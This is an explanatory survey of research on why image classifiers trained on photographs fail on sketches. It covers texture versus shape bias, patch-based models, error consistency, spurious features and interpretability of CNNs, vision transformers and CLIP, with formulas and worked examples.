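Small objects and misleading backgrounds partly explain why ImageNet-A is difficult, but they can hardly explain the low scores on ImageNet-Sketch, where most drawings show one object on blank paper. Taesiri and colleagues also found that the position of the crop made little difference to accuracy on sketches. The usual explanation is that classifiers trained on photographs rely on texture, such as fur or brickwork, which a drawing simplifies or omits. A 2025 study disputes this and suggests that they rely on small shapes instead.

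### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for the texture explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures with less and less information. People and networks both recognised almost all of the 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background and their greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line images produced by an edge-detection program. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't prove the networks needed texture, because silhouettes and line images look unlike any photograph in their training data.

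They therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain contradictory cues. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until it resembles one picture in layout and another in surface appearance. One of these cue-conflict images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9% confidence, and its three highest-scoring classes, none of them a cat, totaled 99.9%.

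The full test had 1,280 such images from 16 broad categories, including cat, bottle and truck. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, they grouped ImageNet's classes into the same 16 categories.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

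$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network names the shape's category for 200 of the 1,280 images, the texture's category for 700, and something else for the other 380. Its shape bias is 200/900, or about 22%. The other 380 answers don't count, although many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Shape bias therefore measures how often a network chooses the shape's category when it names either the shape's or the texture's, not how well it recognises shapes.

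People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings reached 81%, so the low values come largely from the training images.

### Recognising photographs from small patches

ImageNet training can produce a texture bias only if small surface details are enough to tell most of the classes apart. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that they are. They modified a ResNet-50 so that it scores each small patch of an image separately and then averages the scores. They called the result BagNet. Its raw score for class $k$ is

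$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_k \cdot f(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $N$ patches, $f$ turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers, and $w_k$ holds the weights for the class. An average is the same in any order, so BagNet cannot use the arrangement of the patches. A picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a complete bicycle.

BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet using patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard input, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17×17 pixels, it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the useful patches had little to do with the object. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

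BagNets show that patches are sufficient for classification, and Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, an ordinary network, makes little use of how parts are arranged. They scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but lost the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did.

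However, a 33-pixel patch can contain small shapes, such as an eye or a beak, as well as texture. In BagNet's heatmaps, most of the evidence was around the edges of objects and, for animals, on eyes and legs. BagNets are therefore good evidence that local information suffices, but that information may be texture, small shapes or both.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the networks rely on small shapes. They object that the "texture" in cue-conflict images also includes colour and pieces of outline. For example, an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs still contains parts of chairs. Style transfer also covers the background, so an aeroplane with the texture of clocks has clocks all around it, and the texture category fills much more of the picture than the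 shape category does. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. This could affect the human results but not the networks' results.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they used patch shuffling, which cuts an image into a grid of square tiles and randomly rearranges them. In a standard input, a 3×3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide. Each tile can hold an animal's whole head, so shuffling mainly disrupts the global shape. A 6×6 grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling also breaks up parts such as the head. Burgert and colleagues call this suppressing local shape.

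To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour $q$ in the new value of pixel $p$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac{\|I(p)-I(q)\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is a pixel's colour, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. Neighbouring hairs in a dog's coat have similar colours, so the filter blends them together. A dark dog against a bright sky keeps its outline, because pixels on opposite sides of the edge differ too much to have much influence on each other.

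Twenty people and a range of models classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
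| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues then tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, scoring its accuracy on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is its accuracy on unaltered images. Its average score was 0.62 with texture reduced and 0.24 with local shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape lowered accuracy more than reducing texture did for 88% of the classes. The model relied unusually little on local shape to recognize zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, and unusually heavily on texture to recognize stingrays and American alligators.

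Reducing texture lowers accuracy more here than in the 16-category test, where the basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy. Telling a dog from a cat probably requires less surface detail than telling one breed of dog from another. The 800 photographs were also easy, since most were among those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 classes, so the 0.62 is the better guide to how much texture matters there.

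### What the two treatments also damage

The gap between 0.62 and 0.24 isn't a fair comparison of texture and local shape, because the two treatments weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of each on 800 images, using local contrast and fine detail to represent texture and the similarity of edges to represent shape. By these measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas patch shuffling with a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The filter also removed about 20% of the shape. Stronger blurring removed more texture but also more shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it.

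Patch shuffling damages all kinds of local information near the seams between tiles. A 33-pixel square placed at random on the shuffled image lies entirely within one tile about 44% of the time with a 3×3 grid, but only about 2% of the time with a 6×6 grid. With the 6×6 grid, even a BagNet, which ignores how patches are arranged, would receive few of its usual patches intact.

The seams also add straight edges that were not in the photograph. As a check, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams on photographs without moving any tiles. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with full shuffling. With a 4×4 grid, it kept 81% with the seams alone and 55% with shuffling. The seams therefore account for a good part of the loss, though some of their effect may come from interrupting real edges. The seams could also add fine detail that resembles texture,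 and the measure of texture would miss this because its formula caps the result at 100%.

These problems make the size of the difference uncertain, but they don't affect the finding that a ResNet-50 can lose about half the measured texture and still recognise most of what it recognised before. That finding is evidence against the idea that it relies on texture alone.

### How both results can be right

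A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, small, local shapes add 3 points to the score for "cat", fur adds 2, and the closest rival class has 2.5. Without the fur, "cat" still leads by 3 to 2.5. Without the local shapes, it trails by 2 to 2.5, so this network needs local shape more than texture. If elephant skin then replaces the fur and also covers the background, so that texture counts double, "elephant" gets 4 points and "cat" gets 3. This network would look texture-biased in the cue-conflict test and shape-reliant in the suppression test.

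The two studies also differ in whether they call small, recognisable details "shape", which explains part of their disagreement. In a cue-conflict image, the shape answer depends mostly on the object's large contours, but the image that supplies the texture also contains many small shapes. A repeated chair leg counts as texture in that test, while Burgert and colleagues would call it local shape.

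In both results the global outline plays a minor role, which matters most for sketches. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when a 3×3 shuffle broke up the outline. Texture also did not make up for broken local shapes. The title of the 2025 paper is stronger than its experiments support, because they don't overturn the finding that ResNet-50's answers usually follow the texture in cue-conflict images. They do give good reason not to treat that finding as a complete account of how the network recognises ordinary photographs.

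### What each account predicts for sketches

A low score on ImageNet-Sketch can't show whether classifiers depend on texture or local shape, because sketches would be hard in either case. If classifiers depend on texture, they fail on drawings because the texture is gone. If they depend on local shape, they fail because people draw the small parts differently from how they look in photographs. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* points out that people can recognise a face drawn as a circle with two dots, or a house drawn as a square and a triangle. A dot looks little like a photographed eye, but the drawing preserves the arrangement of the parts, which seems to matter least to a ResNet-50.

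The texture account predicts that classifiers should find shaded pencil drawings easier than bare outlines, while the local-shape account predicts that they should also do fairly well on a clean outline with accurate eyes, ears and paws. Geirhos and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave networks line images made by an edge-detection program. The program traces the contours of a photograph, so small shapes keep their proportions and positions. The networks still did far worse than people.

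This result counts against the simplest version of the local-shape account. The account could still hold if networks learn to recognise an edge as the border between two surfaces, and a thin dark line on white paper doesn't look enough like one. Sketches would then be hard partly because line drawings are unfamiliar, whichever cue the network uses. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. ResNet-50 keeps about 30% of its ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 62% on photographs whose texture has been reduced with a bilateral filter. But the filter leaves about half the texture in place, and a drawing may leave almost none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of missing texture from that of unfamiliarity.

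*From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) compared networks' internal activations for photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects. It used representational similarity analysis, which measures how much a network's activations differ between each pair of objects. Doing this separately for photographs and drawings gives two tables of differences. If the tables match, the network relates the objects to one another in the same way in both media, for example with more similar activations for two animals than for an animal and a tool.

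Singer and colleagues found a highly similar structure across the three kinds of picture in a convolutional network trained on photographs, even though such networks classify drawings poorly. The network therefore seems to contain much of the information needed to recognise a drawing, with something going wrong before it assigns a label. A network that had learned only texture would be unlikely to show this similarity, because photographs and sketches of an object share so little texture.

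### Does shape bias predict sketch accuracy?

If texture bias were the main reason for failure, classifiers with more shape bias should do better on sketches. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the original cue-conflict test, but it scores 10% on ImageNet-Sketch, less than half of ResNet-50's 23%. This gives some reason to doubt that texture bias is the main cause, but AlexNet is also a weaker classifier in general, so a fair test has to compare networks of the same design.

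Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) did this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. None was trained on images from outside ImageNet. The table shows some of the most informative cases, with shape bias as a fraction and accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.15 | 24.09 |
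| Updated recipe from the torchvision library | 0.17 | 80.34 | 28.44 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, which vary the training images | 0.52 | 75.80 | 32.62 |
| Training on noisy images | 0.51 | 67.22 | 19.99 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.53 | 18.57 |
| Training only on repainted photographs | 0.81 | 60.18 | 30.09 |

Two of these networks have a shape bias of about 0.5, but one recognises nearly 13 percentage points more of the sketches. The updated recipe slightly lowers shape bias but raises sketch accuracy by about 4 points. Among the 15 adversarially trained networks, sketch accuracy rose slightly with shape bias to a peak of 25.3% at a bias of 0.34, then fell below 20% once the bias approached 0.7. Those networks also became much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

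The last row is the best evidence for shape bias. The network trained only on repainted photographs has by far the highest shape bias in the table and keeps half of its ImageNet accuracy on sketches, compared with about a third for the original recipe. However, training on repainted photographs may also have made it more used to pictures that look like artwork, so we can't tell from this comparison whether its greater reliance on shape caused the improvement.

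Gavrikov and Keuper also found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and a set of repainted photographs, after excluding adversarially trained networks. The correlation is probably weaker for sketches alone, because texture in the repainted photographs is uninformative by design and networks trained on such images score about 91% on them. Across their wider set of tests, no single bias predicted how well a network performed on unfamiliar images. Networks with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

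Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) had found a similar mismatch in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias but were less robust to random image degradation. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. A network can therefore become more like people on the cue-conflict test while becoming less like them on other tests.

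### Do people and networks miss the same drawings?

The 2021 study also compared people with 52 models on the same 17 sets of unusual images, one of which consisted of sketches from ImageNet-Sketch. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers. As in the earlier experiments, they saw each image briefly, followed by noise, and chose among 16 categories. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to models that process an image in a single pass.

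The best models matched or exceeded people on most of the 17 sets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average across all of them. This is weak evidence about sketches, because 12 of the sets are photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar changes. The short viewing time may also lower human scores, and choosing among 16 categories is much easier than choosing among ImageNet-Sketch's 1,000 classes.

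Two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on completely different images. To detect this, the researchers used error consistency, which measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images more often than chance would produce. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, and their successes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The first term covers images that both get right, and the second covers images that both get wrong. With an observed agreement of $c_{\text{obs}}$, error consistency is

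$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person recognises 80 of 100 sketches and a network recognises 60. Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. If both are right on 55 sketches and both are wrong on 15, they agree on 70, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70-0.56}{1-0.56} \approx 0.32.$$

A second network with the same accuracy might share 48 successes and 8 failures with the person. Its agreement with the person would be 0.56, and its error consistency would be 0. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two networks. Even a network that succeeded only on sketches the person also recognised would have an error consistency of just 0.55, because the difference in accuracy means they must disagree on 20 sketches.

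Despite its name, the measure counts shared successes as well as shared errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains that errors matter most in practice, because people and networks often get most images right, and agreement on easy images reveals little about how either recognised them. For instance, two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of the images even if they share no errors.

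Geirhos and colleagues found that people and models still made different errors across the 17 sets, although the best models had caught up in accuracy. Most models made similar errors, even when they were trained very differently. Training on much larger datasets brought models' errors closer to people's on some sets but not others. High accuracy on unusual images therefore does not show that a model recognises them the way people do.

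People may not need any special process to recognise a drawing. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that information about an object's category appears in the brain about as quickly for abstract drawings as for colour photographs. Recognising heavily degraded or partly hidden objects can require later brain areas to send signals back to earlier ones, but the timing gave no sign of this for drawings. If people recognise drawings without this feedback, an ordinary image classifier's single pass through its layers should not by itself prevent it from recognising sketches.

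## What do the models' internal features show?

Experiments with altered photographs and drawings show which changes make a classifier fail, but not where in the network the error begins. Researchers look for that point by examining the numbers the network computes between the image and the class scores.

### Units, directions, layers and circuits

Just before it computes the class scores, ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit, also called a neuron. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of these activations:

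$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Because this is a sum, a researcher can see how many points each unit added to each class.

Often no single unit matches anything a person could name, but a weighted sum of units does, such as 0.8 times one unit plus 0.6 times another. If the activations are coordinates in a 2,048-dimensional space, this sum measures how far the image lies in one direction. A per-layer readout applies the final classifier to an earlier layer, or to a single patch of the image, to find which class would score highest there. A circuit is a set of units in successive layers and the connections through which the earlier units affect the later ones.

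These methods can help separate three kinds of failure. When ResNeXt-50 labelled a garter snake on stony ground "stone wall", it may never have formed the right feature, in which case no unit responded to the snake. Or the right feature may have been outweighed, for example if the snake added 5 points to "garter snake" while the stones added 7 to "stone wall". A feature can also be tied to the wrong class, as when a unit that responds to bird feeders adds points to "hummingbird". A network that lacks a feature has to learn it from new training images, but one whose features are outweighed could improve by combining them differently.

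### Features tied to the wrong class

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for misleading units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose this kind of network because its units tend to match things people can name. For each of 232 classes, they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score (mean activation multiplied by weight) and took the top five, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

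Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to activate the unit more strongly. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 pairs (13.8%), across 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

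Singla and Feizi had picked classes with unusually high or low accuracy, which might not have been typical. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found a similar share of spurious pairs, 630 of 5,000. At least one spurious unit appeared in 357 classes.

A unit's activation on images of water shows only that the two go together. To test whether ordinary classifiers rely on such features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of the picture that activated the unit:

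$$x' = x + \sigma\,(\varepsilon \odot m)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is random, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and the mask $m$ runs from 0 where the unit's heatmap is dark to 1 where it is bright. At the strength used in the test, a person can still recognise everything in the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on training images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

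Water usually covers more of the picture than a duck's head and so receives more noise, but the trend was similar when the researchers made the total noise comparable. The drake is an extreme case, however. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature did at least 20% more damage than noise on some part of the object. This criterion is lenient because it can be met by comparing the most damaging background region with the least damaging part of the object. Across all the classes, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as noise on objects did.

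Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a stricter criterion. They called a spurious feature harmful only if it makes a classifier name the class when the object is absent. They also looked for directions instead of single units. For each class, they listed every unit's contribution $w_{kj}\phi_j$ to the score on each training image, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists varied most. If some hummingbird photographs include a feeder and others don't, the difference can appear as one such direction. The class score then splits into a constant and one contribution $\alpha_l$ from each direction:

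$$z_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

The researchers took the 128 directions with the most variation in each class. For each direction, they altered a plain grey image to maximize $\alpha_l$, and they kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. If an image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, this suggests that a feeder is enough to produce that label. One researcher checked the ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. A second person then removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 spurious directions in 233 classes.

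Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained only the misleading feature. Four ImageNet classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders with no hummingbirds, even when bees, which have their own ImageNet class, were sitting on the feeder. This supports one of the associations that Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed in misclassified photographs. It also shows that a cue doesn't have to be in most of the training images, since the feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

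The same split of the score allows a direct intervention, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It subtracts whatever the spurious directions $S_k$ add to the class:

$$z_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder gets 11 points for "hummingbird", 4 of them from the feeder, and 9 points for "bee". Without the feeder's contribution, "hummingbird" falls to 7 and "bee" wins. Neuhaus and colleagues report that SpuFix makes classifiers depend less on the spurious features and barely affects ordinary accuracy, even in networks other than the one where they found the directions. This is better evidence than a heatmap because they changed one part of the calculation and the predictions changed as expected.

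Both surveys started from ImageNet's training photographs, so they can't show how many errors on ImageNet-A come from spurious features. Running SpuFix on ImageNet-A would give a rough estimate, since it should correct errors caused only by a known spurious feature.

### When the right feature is outweighed

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) studied images whose object and background favour different classes. They cut objects out of ImageNet validation photographs, filled the holes with software, and pasted objects from 918 classes onto 1,137 of the resulting backgrounds. Using composites instead of natural photographs like those in ImageNet-A let them control how unrelated the object and background were.

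They measured this using the final-layer weights of existing classifiers. If $u_i$ is the list of weights for class $i$, the distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The distance between two classes is small when a network scores them from similar features. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They then compared the class of the pasted object with the class of the object originally in the scene.

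All 35 models tested became less accurate as this distance grew, scoring 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related combinations than on the most closely related ones. This trend is an average over many scenes, and it reversed for some backgrounds, more often in human environments than in nature. The backgrounds alone also helped the models identify objects. Six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

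To see what happened inside a network, Bersch and colleagues ran 75,000 composites through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. The model also has a class token, an extra list of numbers that combines information from the patches and is used to produce the final answer. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately and counted how many patches were classified as the pasted object.

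A wrong final answer counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 of the 196 patches gave the correct class. This happened in 14.1% of the composites. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was still among the network's top five, usually in second place. For the other errors, the correct class was in the top five only 37% of the time.

The correct patches also tended to form a compact cluster, while those supporting the wrong answer were more scattered. Bersch and colleagues used this pattern to try to recover the lost answers. They replaced the top class with the runner-up if the two scores were close, the two classes were not too similar, and the runner-up's patches were more tightly clustered in the second-to-last layer. The rule corrected 4,705 errors and spoiled 456 correct answers, which raised accuracy by

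$$\frac{4{,}705-456}{75{,}000} \approx 5.7$$

percentage points. They had chosen the cut-offs on the same 75,000 images, so this figure is probably too optimistic. When they applied the same rule to four other transformers without adjusting it, the gains were much smaller.

| Vision transformer | Accuracy on composites | Found but lost, share of all composites | Found but lost, share of errors | Gain from the rule (points) |
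|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 33% | 5.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 20% | 1.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 17% | 1.9 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 31% | 1.9 |

The network had therefore detected the object in between a tenth and a third of the errors, at least by this measure. In most of the other errors, hardly any patches gave the correct class. These other errors also account for most of the accuracy ViT-B/16 lost as the background became less related. An unrelated background thus seems to do more harm by preventing patches from giving the correct class than by causing other classes to outweigh it in the final prediction.

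The number of patch readouts that give the right class measures how widely the correct answer has spread through the network, and only partly where the network detected the object. By the last layer, each patch has exchanged information with all the others over many layers, so a patch that gives the right class may be repeating information from elsewhere. In clear successes, an average of 142 of the 196 patches gave the object's class, which is probably far more than the object covered.

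Bersch and colleagues also found that in the lost cases, the class token moved away from the correct class in the final layer while the patches moved towards it. This contrast follows partly from the definition of a lost case, which requires a wrong final answer and many correct patches. The researchers acknowledge that the cause of these errors is unresolved. A faulty class token can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-RelPos-B/16, which averages its patches instead of using a class token, had a similar share of lost cases.

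The same test would need adjusting for ImageNet-A, because many of its photographs show an object that would cover at most about 12 patches. Even if every patch on the object gave the correct class, such a photograph would reach the threshold of 20 patches only if enough patches outside the object gave that class too.

### Do photographs and drawings share features?

A network trained on photographs may have no feature that responds to the same object in both photographs and drawings, but CLIP has at least some. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes several. One unit in the second-to-last layer of a CLIP ResNet responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of Spider-Man and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares such units to a neuron in the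 human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a unit for human faces in Inception v1, an older network, hardly responds to drawn faces.

Spider-Man is an unusually favourable example, because he began as a comic-book character and the web has many captioned drawings of him. The comparison is also loose, since it is between a unit for one character in one network and a unit for faces in another. These units show that CLIP can represent a photograph and a drawing with the same feature, but not how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have such a feature or how much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on such features.

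In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) investigated shared features more systematically. They trained their own CLIP models on captioned photographs combined with DomainNet images in various styles, so they knew which drawings each model had seen. They then tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
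|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes outside DomainNet, instead of the DomainNet sketches | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art, infographics and doodles helped the model recognise sketches it had never seen, but adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, treating the look of a sketch as evidence for the classes it had seen as sketches, which were also possible answers in the test. The look of a sketch would then be another feature tied to the wrong class. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points when the extra sketches showed only classes that were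 not possible answers. This fits the explanation, though those sketches also came from a different collection.

To look for shared features, Kempf and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations. This is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$\hat a = W_g\,\max(0,\;W_f\,a)$$

Training makes $\hat a$ as close as possible to the original list $a$, with a penalty that keeps most of the intermediate numbers at zero. The directions that remain active are often easier to interpret than single units. For each class, the researchers compared the most important directions in different styles. Models trained on photographs and four other styles shared 4.1 percentage points more of these directions for sketches than models trained on photographs alone. An increase was expected, but this one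 is small. The researchers compared at most 20 directions per class, so it amounts to less than one extra shared direction.

Doodles from Quick Draw were the clearest failure. A model trained on doodles of some classes and on images in every other style recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style. When they used only captions that did not name the style, the representations of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles from the remaining classes fell to 0.7%.

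They therefore compared circuits. For each combination of class and style, such as doodled dogs or painted dogs, they found the units that contributed most to the prediction, and then the earlier units that most influenced those. These units and their connections formed a small graph. They scored the similarity of two graphs by comparing each unit together with its neighbours, on a scale where identical graphs score 1. The average similarity was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. Doodles also shared fewer important units with the other styles.

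Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model has to share enough features and circuits between styles to generalise. If CLIP processes doodles with separate circuits, the features it learned from painted or photographed dogs can't help it recognise doodled ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is small, and only one style failed this badly. Doodles also look less like the other styles, so a separate circuit could be a result of that difference as much as a cause of the failure. A stronger test would be to make a model share circuits between styles and check whether it then recognised more doodles.

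### Outlier features in CLIP

Crabbé and colleagues looked for general differences between the features of robust models and those of other models, without trying to explain individual errors. They examined the models from their robustness comparison, which included 16 robust CLIP image encoders with five network designs, the fine-tuned versions of these encoders, four networks trained only on ImageNet labels, and three CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original web captions.

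Those three CLIP models are the most useful comparison, because they learned from text as CLIP normally does but weren't robust. The one trained on picture titles scored 25% on ImageNet and an average of 9% on the five shifted test sets. OpenAI's CLIP with the same ResNet-50 design scored 60% and 44%. A feature found in both the robust and the non-robust CLIP models therefore can't explain the difference in robustness.

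Looking at the output of the robust encoders, the researchers noticed that a few numbers were far larger than the rest. Such outlier features were already known from large language models. To measure them, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie very far from the average. For an activation list $h$ with $d$ numbers, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

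They averaged this over all the test images. The fourth power gives distant values far more weight, since a value 10 standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 to the sum, while a value 1 standard deviation away adds 1.

The reference value is 3 because that is the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the bell curve that activations would roughly follow if none of them stood out. For a normal variable $t$ with mean 0 and variance 1, integration by parts gives $E[t^4] = 3E[t^2] = 3$.

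A made-up list of ten activations shows the effect of one outlier:

$$(-2,\,-1,\,-1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,2)$$

Its mean is 0, its variance is 1.2 and the average fourth power is 3.6, so its kurtosis is $3.6/1.2^2 = 2.5$. Now replace the final 2 with 12. The mean becomes 1, and the distances from it are −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 and 11. The variance is 14.2 and the average fourth power is 1,475.8, which gives

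$$\frac{1{,}475.8}{14.2^2} \approx 7.3$$

The single outlier supplies 99% of the sum of fourth powers.

Most of the robust CLIP encoders, including some from each of the five designs, had a kurtosis well above 3. The networks trained only on ImageNet labels and the CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs had values close to 3. Fine-tuning a robust encoder on ImageNet lowered its kurtosis.

### Privileged directions and concepts

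A large activation affects the answer only if the final layer uses it. Crabbé and colleagues checked this with a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix $W$, which turns the encoder's output into class scores:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This splits the calculation into separate steps. Each step measures how far the activations extend in direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and distributes it over the classes in the proportions given by $u_i$. A direction matters if $\sigma_i$ is large and the activations tend to point along it, so the researchers defined its importance as

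$$\text{importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\cos(v_i, h^{(n)})\big|$$

where $h^{(n)}$ is the activation list for image $n$ of $N$. Suppose there are three directions with $\sigma$ values of 6, 3 and 1 and average cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Their importances are 0.54, 0.06 and 0.02, so the top direction is 2.6 times as important as the average one. Crabbé and colleagues call a direction privileged if it stands out strongly in this way.

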